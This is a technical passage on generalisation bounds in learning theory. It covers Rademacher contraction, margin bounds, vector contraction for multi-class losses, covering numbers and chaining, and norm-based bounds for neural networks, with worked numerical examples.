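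The large Lipschitz constant, 2(B + Y), partly reflects the larger scale of the loss. When B = Y = 1, the constant and the largest loss are both 4, so dividing the loss by 4 gives a 1-Lipschitz loss in [0,1], as in the running example.

### The margin bound

Linear classifiers predict the sign of w·x, and their 0–1 loss jumps when w·x crosses zero. Contraction does not apply to a loss with a jump, so the standard approach bounds the 0–1 loss above by a sloping function. The margin of h on an example is y h(x), which is positive when the sign is right and large when the prediction is also far from zero. The ramp loss with parameter γ equals 1 for margins up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at margin γ, and stays there. It lies between the 0–1 loss and the loss that equals 1 for margins up to γ and 0 for larger margins.

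The ramp loss is 1/γ-Lipschitz in the prediction. For linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ B on inputs with ‖x‖ ≤ R, contraction bounds the average of the ramp losses by BR/(γ√n). With probability at least 1 − δ, every such predictor therefore satisfies

P( y h(x) ≤ 0 ) ≤ (1/n) Σ rampᵧ(yᵢ h(xᵢ)) + 2BR/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Bandeira and colleagues derive this with the larger confidence term for empirical averages. The smaller term is enough here because BR/√n bounds the average on every sample.

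The bound does not depend on the dimension, but choosing γ involves a trade-off, since a larger γ reduces the sum of the last two terms and increases the fraction of training examples with margins of at most γ. With B = R = 1, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the last two terms add up to 0.21 for γ = 0.1 and 0.05 for γ = 0.5. Suppose that a classifier has margins of at most 0.1 on 2% of its training examples, and of at most 0.5 on 20%. Its error is then at most 0.23 using γ = 0.1 and at most 0.25 using γ = 0.5.

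Strictly, we have to choose γ before seeing the data. To choose afterwards from the six values 1, 1/2, …, 1/32, we can give each a sixth of the failure probability, which raises the confidence term only from 0.012 to 0.015. Margins much smaller than 1/32 are useless at this sample size, because the middle term alone exceeds 1 once γ is below 0.02.

Bandeira and colleagues use the bound to explain the support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the margin. Its hard-margin form requires y w·x ≥ 1 on every training example and makes ‖w‖ as small as possible. With γ = 1, the ramp losses are all zero and ‖w‖ determines the bound. The soft-margin form allows violations and minimises the hinge loss. Unlike the ramp loss, the hinge loss is convex, and it is never below the ramp loss with γ = 1.

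The derivation works for any H with a small Rademacher average. An important example is the class of voting classifiers, which take a weighted average of M base classifiers with values ±1. For any given signs, the best weighted average puts all its weight on a single base classifier, so averaging does not increase the Rademacher average, which is at most √(2 ln M/n). The middle term of the margin bound then becomes (2/γ) √(2 ln M/n), which is about 0.15 for M = 1,000, n = 10,000 and γ = 0.5.

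### The running example, compared fairly

In the running example, the loss is 1-Lipschitz, so by contraction the Rademacher average of the loss class is at most 0.01, the same bound as for the linear class. This completes the proof that the gap is at most 0.032, whereas the single-scale cover gives a bound of 0.71.

Contraction by itself deserves little credit for the difference. Covers obey a Lipschitz rule as well. If two predictions differ by at most ε/L, their losses differ by at most ε, so a cover of the predictions at radius ε/L gives a cover of the losses at radius ε:

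N(ε, φ∘H) ≤ N(ε/L, H).

The covering-number rule has a one-line proof, and the calculation behind 0.71 used it with L = 1. Applying the rule in Dudley's entropy integral and changing variables puts the same factor L in front of the integral as contraction does, so contraction gives no better dependence on L.

Contraction acts directly on the Rademacher average, so we can use the explicit calculation for the linear class, which needs no covering numbers. A proof without contraction would have to cover the loss class and accept any looseness the cover adds to the bound.

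Random signs alone would not have improved the guarantee. With the constants in *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers*, the single-scale cover bound on the average is ε + √( ln N(ε)/2n ) for functions in [0,1]. For the (1 + 2/ε)^1,000 balls from the volume argument, the best ε gives about 0.48. Symmetrisation doubles this to 0.96, which is worse than the 0.52 from the union bound at its best radius. The dimension-free covers mentioned earlier do much better. If a cover is the only way to bound the average of H, contracting first saves little beyond some bookkeeping.

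### A tight bound for large-margin halfspaces

The margin bound has an obvious weakness. Its middle term is 2BR/(γ√n) even for a classifier with no training margin below γ, where one would hope for a fast rate. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, settled how far it can improve. A halfspace is the region on one side of a hyperplane, here the set where w·x is positive. Take inputs of norm at most 1, and let q be the fraction of training examples on which w has margin at most γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length 1 and every γ between 1/√n and 1 satisfy

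risk ≤ q + c [ √( q ( ln(e/q)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ],

where risk means the probability of a wrong label and c is an absolute constant. When q is zero, the square root vanishes and the error is of order 1/(γ²n), up to a logarithm. When q is a fixed fraction, the square root is of order 1/(γ√n), as in the ordinary margin bound.

Each earlier bound was good in only part of this range. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor's 1999 bound, proved with covers, had ln²(n)/(γ²n) under the square root, and Bartlett and Mendelson removed the logarithms with Rademacher averages. In 2020, Grønlund and colleagues obtained an interpolating bound with q ln(n)/(γ²n) under the root, which is better than the Rademacher bound for small q but worse for constant q. They also proved a lower bound, which the 2025 result matches for all q and γ in the range, so only the constant is left to improve.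 The 2025 result improves the main term of the 2020 bound by a factor of √( ln n / ln(e/q) ), or about 1.7 for n = 10,000 and q = 0.1. Larsen and Schalburg concede that one might call this small. They also leave the constant c unspecified, so one would still use the ordinary margin bound to compute an actual number at n = 10,000.

The proof uses both counting and contraction. It multiplies w by a random matrix with k rows and rounds the result to a grid of roughly exp(ck) points, few enough for a union bound. The rounding changes the margin on a given example by more than γ/2 with probability at most about exp(−γ²k/c). Grønlund and colleagues added this probability to their bound in full, so they needed k of order at least ln(γ²n)/γ² to make it negligible. A larger k adds grid points, which weakens the union bound.

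Larsen and Schalburg observed that the rounding causes about as much error on the sample as on the distribution, so most of it cancels. The Rademacher average can bound what remains, which is the gap between an expectation and a sample average, uniformly over w. Contraction applies if the probability of a rounding error depends on w only through the margin. This holds when the inputs have length 1, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of a Gaussian random matrix. After they smooth out a jump, much as the ramp does for the 0–1 loss, the function has a Lipschitz constant of roughly exp(−γ²k/c)/γ. Contraction then bounds the remaining error by about exp(−γ²k/c)/(γ√n). The additional factor 1/(γ√n) allows a smaller k, of order ln(e/q)/γ², which produces the logarithm in the final bound.

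*Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) extends the technique to votes over M base classifiers, with ln M in the numerators of the bound. This bound is also tight, except possibly when n is exponentially large in a power of M. Larsen and Schalburg could not extend the technique to infinite base classes of finite VC dimension, where a gap remains.

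### Where contraction fails

The contraction inequality does not apply to the 0–1 loss of a real-valued predictor, because that loss has no finite Lipschitz constant. Let the n inputs be orthonormal, which requires dimension at least n. Linear predictors with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 then have a Rademacher average of exactly 1/√n. But for any signs σᵢ, the weight vector (1/√n) Σ σᵢxᵢ predicts all of them correctly, so the 0–1 losses have a Rademacher average of 1/2 for every n. No constant multiple of 1/√n stays above 1/2 as n grows, so no proof could extend the inequality to this loss. The margins in this example are only 1/√n, and the margin bound is correctly vacuous.

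An unbounded loss can invalidate the contraction step, McDiarmid's inequality, or both. Squared loss gets steeper without limit as predictions or labels grow, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L, which contraction requires. Hinge loss is also unbounded, but its slope never exceeds 1, so symmetrisation and contraction still work. Only McDiarmid's inequality fails, because a single example could change the empirical risk by any amount. In regression with neural networks, Jiao and colleagues clip the outputs to a fixed interval. Clipping is 1-Lipschitz, so it does not increase the Rademacher average. If only the labels are unbounded, using a separate Lipschitz constant of 2(B + |yᵢ|) for each example keeps the expected Rademacher average of the linear class finite as long as the labels have a finite second moment, but the high-probability step then needs a different inequality.

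The most serious restriction is that the loss on an example must depend on a single number, the prediction at that example. Many losses don't meet this condition. The loss of a classifier with several outputs, for example, depends on a whole vector of scores and needs a separate inequality. Reward models, which developers train on human preferences to fine-tune language models, are a milder case. Their usual loss is the logistic loss of the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Contraction applies because this difference is a single number, and the Rademacher average of the differences is at most the sum of the Rademacher averages for the two sets of responses. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) use a loss that compares two such differences and therefore depends on four scores. They clip one of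 the differences, which a further contraction can handle. However, they build about twice as many comparisons as there are preferences, so some comparisons share preferences and are not independent, and symmetrisation would need more care.

Contraction can apply even when the loss depends on the hypothesis in a complicated way, as long as one number per example controls that dependence. In *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks*, Balcan, Goyal and Sharma (2025) study how to choose the penalty in regularised regression from T related tasks. The hypothesis is the penalty, which affects the validation loss only through the regression fitted with it. They extend contraction to classes that are Lipschitz in another function class. For sub-Gaussian data (roughly, data with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's) and enough examples per task,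 their error bound does not grow with the dimension d, whereas the worst-case bound is of order √(d/T).

In other problems, the change in the loss cannot be bounded by a constant times the change in the network's value. Jiao and colleagues analyse the Deep Ritz method, which solves differential equations by training a network to minimise an energy. The energy depends on the network's gradient as well as its value, and two networks can have nearly equal values at a point but very different gradients. The analysis therefore has to control the class of gradients separately.

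Contraction also does not apply directly to adversarial risk. The adversarial loss at xᵢ is the largest loss over a perturbation set around xᵢ, so two hypotheses that agree at xᵢ can have different adversarial losses if they disagree nearby. The loss therefore cannot be written as a function φᵢ of h(xᵢ), and the Rademacher average of H on the original sample is not enough to bound the adversarial risk.

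## Predictors with several outputs: which contraction inequality to use

A classifier for K classes usually computes K scores, h(x) = (h₁(x), …, h_K(x)), and predicts the class with the highest one. Its training loss depends on all the scores at once. The standard choice is softmax cross-entropy,

ℓ(t, y) = ln Σⱼ exp(tⱼ − t_y),

where t is the vector of scores and y is the true class.

The scalar contraction inequality does not apply to predictors with several outputs, because its proof removes the absolute value from |h(x₁) − h′(x₁)| by swapping h and h′. With K scores, the absolute value becomes the length of the vector h(x₁) − h′(x₁), which swapping h and h′ does not make linear.

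With a single sign per example, the Rademacher average of the losses cannot in general be bounded by a constant times L times the expected supremum of ‖(1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)‖. Maurer (2016) gives a counterexample in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*. Let the inputs be n orthonormal vectors, let H contain every linear map that lengthens no vector, and let the loss be the length of the output, which is 1-Lipschitz. For any signs, some map in H keeps the inputs with positive signs and sends the others to zero. Half the signs are positive on average, so the Rademacher average of the losses is at least 1/2. But (1/n) Σ σᵢ xᵢ has length 1/√n, and no map in H makes it longer, so the proposed bound would tend to zero as n grows.

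### A separate sign for every output

Maurer's own inequality uses nK independent signs σᵢₖ, one for each example and output. Suppose each φᵢ is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, so that changing the scores by a vector v changes the loss by at most L‖v‖. Then

E_σ [ sup over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ φᵢ(h(xᵢ)) ] ≤ √2 L · E_σ [ sup over h of (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ σᵢₖ hₖ(xᵢ) ].

The proof again handles one example at a time. The extra ingredient is Khintchine's inequality, which for a fixed vector v gives

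‖v‖ ≤ √2 · E | Σₖ σₖ vₖ |.

The vector (1, 1) gives equality, since its length is √2 and the expected absolute value is 1. Applying the inequality to v = h(x₁) − h′(x₁) bounds the length of v by √2 times the expected absolute value of a linear expression in v. Moving this expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result. Once the new signs are fixed, swapping h and h′ removes the absolute value, as in the scalar proof, and the supremum over pairs splits into two suprema with equal expectations. This replaces the term σ₁φ₁(h(x₁)) with √2 L Σₖ σ₁ₖhₖ(x₁), and the same step works for the remaining examples.

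Before this, authors usually replaced the signs with Gaussian variables and used Slepian's inequality, a deeper result. This approach could add a logarithmic factor. As in the scalar case, a version with absolute values has another factor of 2. Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) state that version with the constant 2√2 in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*.

How fast the right-hand side grows with K depends on how the class constrains its outputs jointly. If each output ranges freely over its own class, the supremum separates, and the right-hand side is √2 L times the sum of the K single-output averages. For linear scores hₖ(x) = wₖ·x with a joint limit Σ ‖wₖ‖² ≤ B², the same calculation as for a single linear predictor bounds the expected supremum by BR√(K/n), where R again bounds the length of the inputs. The joint limit, which bounds the Frobenius norm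 of the weight matrix, reduces the growth from K to √K.

### Losses that respond to the largest change

If every score moves by at most ε, cross-entropy moves by at most 2ε, regardless of the number of classes K. We cannot exploit this bound with the Euclidean inequality, because a change of ε in all K scores has Euclidean length ε√K. The appropriate measure is the largest-coordinate norm, which is the largest absolute value among a vector's entries.

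Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, proved an inequality for losses that are L-Lipschitz in this norm. Let M be the largest Rademacher average of any single output on any sample of n points, and suppose that the scores and losses never exceed β in absolute value. Then

Rad_S(F) ≤ C L √K · M · ( ln(β/M) )^a,

where a can be any exponent above 3/2, and C is an unspecified constant that depends on a.

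The proof bounds the Rademacher average of the loss class with Dudley's entropy integral, which uses covers of that class. The proof builds such a cover by taking, for each output, a cover that is accurate to ε at every sample point, and combining one member from each of the K covers. Some combination is within ε of h in every score, so its losses are within Lε of the losses of h. The number of combinations is the product of the K covering numbers, so the metric entropy is at most K times the largest single-output entropy. Dudley's integral uses the square root of the entropy, so the factor K becomes √K in the bound.

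The loss no longer appears, and the rest of the proof returns to Rademacher averages. It bounds each covering number in terms of the fat-shattering dimension, a scale-sensitive version of the VC dimension, and then bounds that dimension in terms of M. The logarithms come from these two bounds and the integral.

Foster and Rakhlin show that M must be a maximum over all samples, even though the other contraction inequalities use only the sample in hand. Suppose there are K kinds of input, and the k-th score is +1 or −1 on inputs of kind k and 0 on all others, with a free choice of sign for each k. The sample contains n/K inputs of each kind, and the loss is the largest score. Each score is nonzero on only n/K examples, so its Rademacher average on this sample is at most 1/√(nK). The losses can match the random signs separately on each kind of input, so their Rademacher average is at least √(K/(8n)),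 which is larger by a factor of K/√8. But on a sample made up entirely of one kind, that kind's score has a Rademacher average of order 1/√n. M includes such samples, so the inequality with M still holds. One can therefore use averages on the actual sample with a factor of K, or averages on the worst sample with a factor of about √K.

In K-means clustering, the K scores are the squared distances from a point to K centres, and the loss is the smallest of them. For points and centres in the unit ball, the Euclidean inequality gives an error of order K/√n, and the largest-coordinate inequality improves this to the optimal √(K/n), up to logarithms. Foster and Rakhlin also cover the norms in between. If the loss is Lipschitz in the p-norm and all the outputs have equal worst-case averages, the factor is K^(1/2 + 1/p) up to logarithms, which is K at p = 2 and approaches √K as p grows.

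### Cross-entropy with 1,000 classes

The gradient of cross-entropy is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class. If the true class has probability q, its entry in the gradient is −(1 − q), and the other entries are non-negative and sum to 1 − q. The Euclidean length of the gradient is therefore at most √2, and the sum of its absolute values is at most 2. These are the Lipschitz constants in the Euclidean and largest-coordinate norms, respectively.

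Suppose K = 1,000 and n = 10,000, with inputs of norm at most 1 and a separate limit ‖wₖ‖ ≤ 1 for each class. Each output then has a Rademacher average of at most 0.01 on every sample. The Euclidean inequality bounds the Rademacher average of the loss class by √2 × √2 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 20. The largest-coordinate inequality gives 2 × √1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.63, multiplied by C and the logarithmic factor. The factor from the number of classes falls from K = 1,000 to √K ≈ 32.

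The omitted factors matter a great deal, though. Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, prove a closely related bound with explicit constants. In this example, it limits the gap between risk and empirical risk, apart from the confidence term, to

54 √(K/n) · ( 1 + (log₂(√2 n^(3/2) K))^(3/2) ).

This is about 2,900, while the Euclidean inequality gives 40 after symmetrisation. Both bounds are useless, because with scores between −1 and 1 the loss only varies between about 4.9 and 8.9. The largest-coordinate bound grows more slowly with K, but at this sample size it becomes the smaller one only above about 16 million classes. It is therefore informative about how the error grows with K, but one would still use the Euclidean inequality to compute a numerical bound, which falls to 0.4 at 100 million examples.

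### Norm constraints that give logarithmic growth

Foster and Rakhlin's inequality treats the outputs one at a time, so it does not exploit a joint limit on the weights. Under Σ ‖wₖ‖² ≤ B², the weight vector of any single class can have norm B, so M can be as large as it would be with separate limits of B. The resulting bound again grows like √K, with additional logarithmic factors, and is no better than the one from the Euclidean inequality. For two classes with scalar weights, replacing the joint limit with separate limits enlarges a disc to the square around it. With K classes, this replacement can loosen the bound by a factor of √K.

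Lei and colleagues preserve the coupling between classes by expanding the sample. They form nK points, one for each pair of an input xᵢ and a class k, and define a single real-valued function whose value at (xᵢ, k) is wₖ·xᵢ. A cover that is accurate at all nK points approximates every score simultaneously, so they don't need to combine K separate covers. Under the joint limit, the class of these functions has a worst-case Rademacher average of at most BR/√(nK) on the expanded sample. Returning to the n original examples multiplies the bound by √K, which gives BR/√n times a logarithmic factor.

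The table gives the growth in K for cross-entropy under different constraints on linear scores. The group norm is (Σ ‖wₖ‖^p)^(1/p), and the trace norm is the sum of the singular values of the weight matrix.

| Constraint on the weights | Euclidean contraction | Largest-coordinate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm (group norm, p = 2) | √K | logarithmic |
| Trace norm | √K | logarithmic |
| Group norm, p > 2 | K^(1 − 1/p) | K^(1/2 − 1/p), with logarithms |
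| Separate limit for each class (p = ∞) | K | √K, with logarithms |

More generally, growth is only logarithmic for all group norms and Schatten norms with p ≤ 2. A Schatten norm is the p-norm of a matrix's singular values, and p = 1 gives the trace norm. Lei and colleagues also analyse Gaussian averages, which give logarithmic growth for group norms only when p is close to 1.

Their experiments support these growth rates. They took ALOI, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, merged its labels to leave between 10 and 500 classes, and estimated the Rademacher average of the cross-entropy losses from 20 draws of the signs. Under a Frobenius limit, the estimate stayed between 0.785 and 0.83. With separate limits, it grew roughly like √K, as the covering-number analysis predicts. The maximisation is not convex, so the algorithm may have missed the true maximum and underestimated the average.

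### Matching the norm to the loss

Let L₂ be the Lipschitz constant of a loss in the Euclidean norm and L∞ its constant in the largest-coordinate norm. They always satisfy

L₂ ≤ L∞ ≤ √K L₂.

If L₂ and L∞ are of similar size, largest-coordinate covers improve the growth by a factor of √K, up to logarithms. The constants are similar for cross-entropy and for the multi-class hinge loss, which compares the true class's score with the highest of the others. If L∞ is about √K times L₂, the covers lose this advantage and only add logarithms. This happens for the support vector machine of Lee and colleagues, whose loss sums a penalty over the wrong classes. Under a Frobenius-norm limit, its error bound grows like K with Euclidean contraction and like K times a logarithmic factor with covers.

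Some losses depend much more on one score than on the rest. The support vector machine of Weston and Watkins compares the true class with each of the others and adds up the penalties, so the true class's score appears in every term. This makes L₂ of order K, and the Euclidean inequality then gives a bound that grows like K^(3/2) under a Frobenius limit. Lei and colleagues reduce this to K by giving the true class's score its own Lipschitz constant, so that the constant for the whole vector is only √K. The same refinement helps with the top-k hinge loss, which allows a classifier k guesses. Its bound grows like √(K/k), so it stays constant if k is a fixed fraction of K.

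A bound that grows more slowly with K does not imply better predictions, since these bounds concern different losses. Lei and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the Weston–Watkins loss on six datasets. Test accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on four of them, but cross-entropy was ahead by 3 points on a fifth and by almost 6 on ALOI.

The choice of norm also matters in contrastive learning, which trains a representation to place an example closer to a similar one than to k unrelated "negative" examples. The loss depends on k comparisons. An earlier bound by Arora and colleagues grew linearly in k, so with the 65,536 negatives used in one vision system it would need more than four billion training examples. *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses Euclidean contraction to reduce the growth to √k. Covers on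 an expanded sample of nk comparisons, where n is the number of training examples, make it logarithmic. Similar covers are useful for adversarial risk.

Both inequalities remain in use. Wegel and colleagues study models that trade off several prediction tasks, and use the Euclidean inequality because their losses are Lipschitz in that norm. They recommend other contraction inequalities for losses that are Lipschitz in a p-norm with p > 2. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, use the largest-coordinate inequality for two-layer networks that learn to add m numbers modulo K. They analyse the margin, the true class's score minus the highest other score, which changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. For networks with sine activations, they combine the inequality with Dudley's integral to obtain an error bound that doesn't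 depend on the network's width. The bound is of order K/√n, up to logarithms, when the margin is a constant fraction of the network's norm. The guarantee is much weaker for the more common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, because the best known ReLU networks that fit the data have normalised margins that shrink exponentially with m.

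## Bounding the hypothesis class: direct calculation or covering numbers

After contraction, we still have to bound the Rademacher average of the hypothesis class H. We can do this by direct calculation, as for linear predictors, or by using covers of H on the sample. Covers give a better rate than simpler methods for some classes and a worse rate for others. For deep networks, the choice of method can change the bound by many orders of magnitude.

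### Direct calculation with other norms

The Euclidean calculation used the fact that the best w points along the vector (1/n) Σ σᵢxᵢ. A similar argument works for other norms, using the dual norm. The dual norm of a vector v is the largest value of w·v over all w of norm at most 1. If the class consists of all w of norm at most B, the supremum of the signed average is B times the dual norm of (1/n) Σ σᵢxᵢ, and it only remains to find the expected dual norm of this random vector.

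Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, do this for a large family of norms. The p-norm of x is (Σ |xⱼ|^p)^(1/p), and its dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the weights have q-norm at most B and the inputs have p-norm at most R, then for any finite p ≥ 2

Rad_S(H) ≤ BR √( (p − 1)/n ).

For p = 2, each input adds its squared length to the expected squared length of the signed sum. For larger p, each input adds at most p − 1 times its squared p-norm to the expected squared p-norm of the sum, which accounts for the extra factor.

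This bound is useless at q = 1, where p is infinite. Many sparse methods use this case, limiting the sum of the absolute weights. The dual norm is then the largest absolute coordinate, so a weight vector with a single nonzero entry achieves the supremum. Only 2d such vectors matter, one for each coordinate and sign, and the average is at most BR √(2 ln(2d)/n). With B = R = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this is 0.039. If every entry of every input is ±1, the inputs have Euclidean length 31.6 and the Euclidean bound is 0.316. Increasing d to a million would raise the q = 1 bound only to 0.054.

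### The finite-class lemma

The bound for q = 1 is an example of a lemma usually credited to Pascal Massart. Let G contain M functions, each with root mean square at most s on the sample. Then

Rad_S(G) ≤ s √( 2 ln M / n ).

To prove it, write Z_g for the signed sum Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ) and take any λ > 0. By Jensen's inequality,

exp(λ E max Z_g) ≤ E max exp(λ Z_g) ≤ Σ E exp(λ Z_g),

where the last sum runs over the M functions. For a single random sign, E exp(λσa) ≤ exp(λ²a²/2), so each term of the sum is at most exp(λ²ns²/2). Taking logarithms gives E max Z_g ≤ (ln M)/λ + λns²/2. The best λ makes the right-hand side s √(2n ln M), and dividing by n finishes the proof.

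The lemma also applies to infinite classes of classifiers, because only their labellings of the sample matter. A class of ±1 classifiers with VC dimension v produces at most (en/v)^v labellings of n ≥ v points, so its average is at most

√( 2v ln(en/v) / n ).

At v = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.126.

The lemma ignores how similar the functions are, so its bound can be loose. Thresholds on the line produce 10,001 labellings of 10,000 points, so the lemma bounds their average by 0.043, about five times the true value of 0.008. Neighbouring thresholds differ at only one sample point and have almost the same signed average, but the lemma allows for 10,001 unrelated values.

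### Chaining and Dudley's entropy integral

Chaining applies the finite-class lemma to differences between functions, at successively finer scales. Let N₂(ε) be the covering number of F on the sample, with the root mean square difference as the distance, and let s be the largest root mean square of any function in F. Dudley's entropy integral gives

Rad_S(F) ≤ min over α ≥ 0 of [ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N₂(ε)) dε ],

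where the integral runs from α to s. Kakade, in *Dudley’s Theorem and Packing Numbers*, proves it with these constants as follows.

Let εⱼ = s/2ʲ, and let Tⱼ be a smallest cover at radius εⱼ. At radius s the zero function covers the whole class by itself, so T₀ contains only that function. For each f, let fⱼ be a member of Tⱼ within εⱼ of f. Then

f = (f − f_N) + (f_N − f_{N−1}) + … + (f₁ − f₀).

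The remainder f − f_N has root mean square at most ε_N, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its signed average never exceeds ε_N. The link fⱼ − fⱼ₋₁ has root mean square at most εⱼ + εⱼ₋₁ = 3εⱼ, and there are at most |Tⱼ|·|Tⱼ₋₁| ≤ |Tⱼ|² possible links at that level. The finite-class lemma bounds their average by

3εⱼ √( 4 ln|Tⱼ| / n ) = 6εⱼ √( ln N₂(εⱼ) / n ).

Since εⱼ = 2(εⱼ − εⱼ₊₁), the sum over j is at most 12/√n times the area of a staircase under the curve √(ln N₂(ε)). If we stop at the last N with ε_N ≥ 2α, the remainder is at most 4α, which completes the proof.

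Only the fine scales have many links, and those links are short. A single fine cover has just as many members, but they can differ by as much as the width of the class, so the finite-class lemma gives a larger bound.

Stopping the integral at α matters for large classes. *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound* points out that the original integral, which runs down to zero, is infinite when the metric entropy grows like ε^(−p) with p > 2, while the truncated version still gives a rate. The table compares the error from one cover with the error from chaining, omitting constants.

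| Metric entropy at radius ε | One cover | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| k ln(1/ε) | √(k ln n / n) | √(k/n) |
| ε^(−p) with p < 2 | n^(−1/(p+2)) | n^(−1/2) |
| ε^(−2) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) ln n |
| ε^(−p) with p > 2 | n^(−1/(p+2)) | n^(−1/p) |

Bounded linear spaces of dimension k belong in the first row, and Lipschitz functions of p variables have entropy of order ε^(−p). Kakade's example of a better exponent is the class of non-decreasing functions with values in [−1, 1]. A simple cover at radius ε has about n^(1/ε) members, which gives (ln n/n)^(1/3) at one scale and √(ln n/n) with chaining. Direct calculation removes the logarithm. On the sample, every such function is a weighted average of step functions with values ±1, and taking weighted averages of functions does not increase the Rademacher average. The Rademacher average of the class is therefore twice the value for thresholds, or about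 0.016 at n = 10,000.

### VC classes, where chaining removes a logarithm

For a class of VC dimension v, the finite-class lemma gives a bound that depends on the number of labellings of the sample, which grows with n. David Haussler proved that ±1 classifiers of VC dimension v have covers of radius ε with at most e(v + 1)(8e/ε²)^v members, however large the sample. The square root of the logarithm of this number has a finite integral over ε down to zero, so Dudley's bound is of order √(v/n), without the factor √(ln(en/v)) that appears in the finite-class bound.

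No method can improve this order for every sample. If the class can label v points in every possible way, and the sample contains each of them n/v times, some classifier in the class matches the majority of the random signs at each point. The Rademacher average is then about 0.8√(v/n).

At v = 10 and n = 10,000, the finite-class lemma gives a bound of 0.126. Putting Haussler's cover into Dudley's integral with the factor 12 gives 0.87, about seven times larger, although √(v/n) without its constant is only 0.032. With these constants, chaining would give the smaller bound only for samples larger than 10^160. A more careful chaining argument could lower the constant, but at ordinary sample sizes one would use the finite-class lemma to compute a number and chaining to show how the error scales.

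### Linear predictors, where covers add a logarithm

Covers of linear predictors on the sample need not depend on the dimension. The easiest way to show this is to start from the average and work backwards, using a lower bound due to Vladimir Sudakov. Let G(F) be the Gaussian average, which replaces the random signs with independent standard normal variables. Sudakov's bound is that for some universal constant c and every ε,

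G(F) ≥ c ε √( ln N₂(ε) / n ).

Dudley's upper bound is 12 times the area under the curve of √(ln N₂(ε)/n) against ε, and Sudakov's lower bound is c times the area of the largest rectangle that fits under that curve.

The calculation for norm-bounded linear predictors also works with normal variables, so their Gaussian average is at most BR/√n. Kakade and colleagues combine this with Sudakov's bound to get

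ln N₂(ε) ≤ C B²R²/ε²,

where C is another universal constant. The dimension does not appear. But if we now put this cover into Dudley's integral, we do not recover the average we started from. The integral of BR/ε from α to BR is BR ln(BR/α), and the best α is of order BR/√n, so the bound is of order BR (ln n)/√n. If C were 1, then with B = R = 1 and n = 10,000 the bound would be 0.54. Direct calculation gives 0.01. Kakade and colleagues note that older covers of linear classes, due to Tong Zhang, also produce extra logarithms in Dudley's integral.

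A sharper estimate of the covering numbers would not remove the whole loss. Suppose that the variance of the inputs along the k-th of n principal directions is proportional to 1/k, and that these variances sum to 1. Dudley's integral is then too large by a factor of order √(ln n), even with the exact covering numbers.

### Generic chaining and the exact size of the average

Dudley's integral loses this factor because it takes the worst function at each scale and then adds up the scales, although no single function may be the worst at all of them. Michel Talagrand's generic chaining adds up the links for each function before taking the maximum. Take a sequence of increasingly fine partitions of the class, the j-th with at most 2^(2^j) pieces (and just one piece for j = 0), and let Δⱼ(f) be the diameter of the piece that contains f. Define

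γ₂(F) = min over sequences of partitions, max over f in F, of Σ 2^(j/2) Δⱼ(f).

Fernique and Talagrand showed that the Gaussian average G(F) is within a universal constant factor of γ₂(F)/√n, so generic chaining always gives its correct order of magnitude.

Random signs are harder to analyse because they can give a much smaller average than normal variables. For n functions, each equal to 1 at its own sample point and 0 at the others, the signed sum never exceeds 1, but with normal variables its expected maximum is about 3.9 at n = 10,000 and grows without limit as n increases. Sudakov's bound therefore fails for random signs unless one also limits how large the functions can be at individual points.

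Bednorz and Latała (2013), in *On the boundedness of Bernoulli processes*, settled the general case, which had been open for about 25 years. They proved that every function in F splits as f = g + h, where the sample average of |g| and the Gaussian average of the class of all the h are both at most a universal constant times Rad_S(F). Conversely, any such split gives an upper bound on Rad_S(F), because the signed average of g cannot exceed the average of |g|, and a Rademacher average is at most √(π/2) times the Gaussian one. The best split therefore determines Rad_S(F) up to a universal constant.

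This theorem is hard to apply because the constant is unspecified and Bednorz and Latała say that their proof gives little information about the split. Good partitions for γ₂ can also be hard to find. Dudley's integral needs only covering numbers, and Fernique showed that it has the right order for stationary Gaussian averages, which look the same from every point of the class. *Dudley-type bound for stationary Bernoulli processes* (2026) studies the stationary case for random signs.

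### Deep networks, one layer at a time

A network of depth l computes W_l ρ(W_{l−1} … ρ(W₁x)), where each Wⱼ is a weight matrix and ρ is the ReLU activation. Suppose that Wⱼ has Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at most Mⱼ. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bound the average by removing one layer at a time. With h(x) denoting the output of layer l − 1 before the activation, taking the best output weights gives

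Rad_S(H) ≤ M_l E sup ‖(1/n) Σ σᵢ ρ(h(xᵢ))‖ ≤ 2M_l E sup ‖(1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)‖.

The last step removes ρ by contraction. It costs a factor of 2 because the norm acts like an absolute value, and the contraction inequality with absolute values has that extra factor. Repeating the argument down to the first layer gives

Rad_S(H) ≤ 2^(l−1) M₁M₂⋯M_l R/√n.

The network's width does not appear in the bound, but the bound is about 5,200 for depth 20, n = 10,000, inputs of norm at most 1 and every Mⱼ equal to 1.

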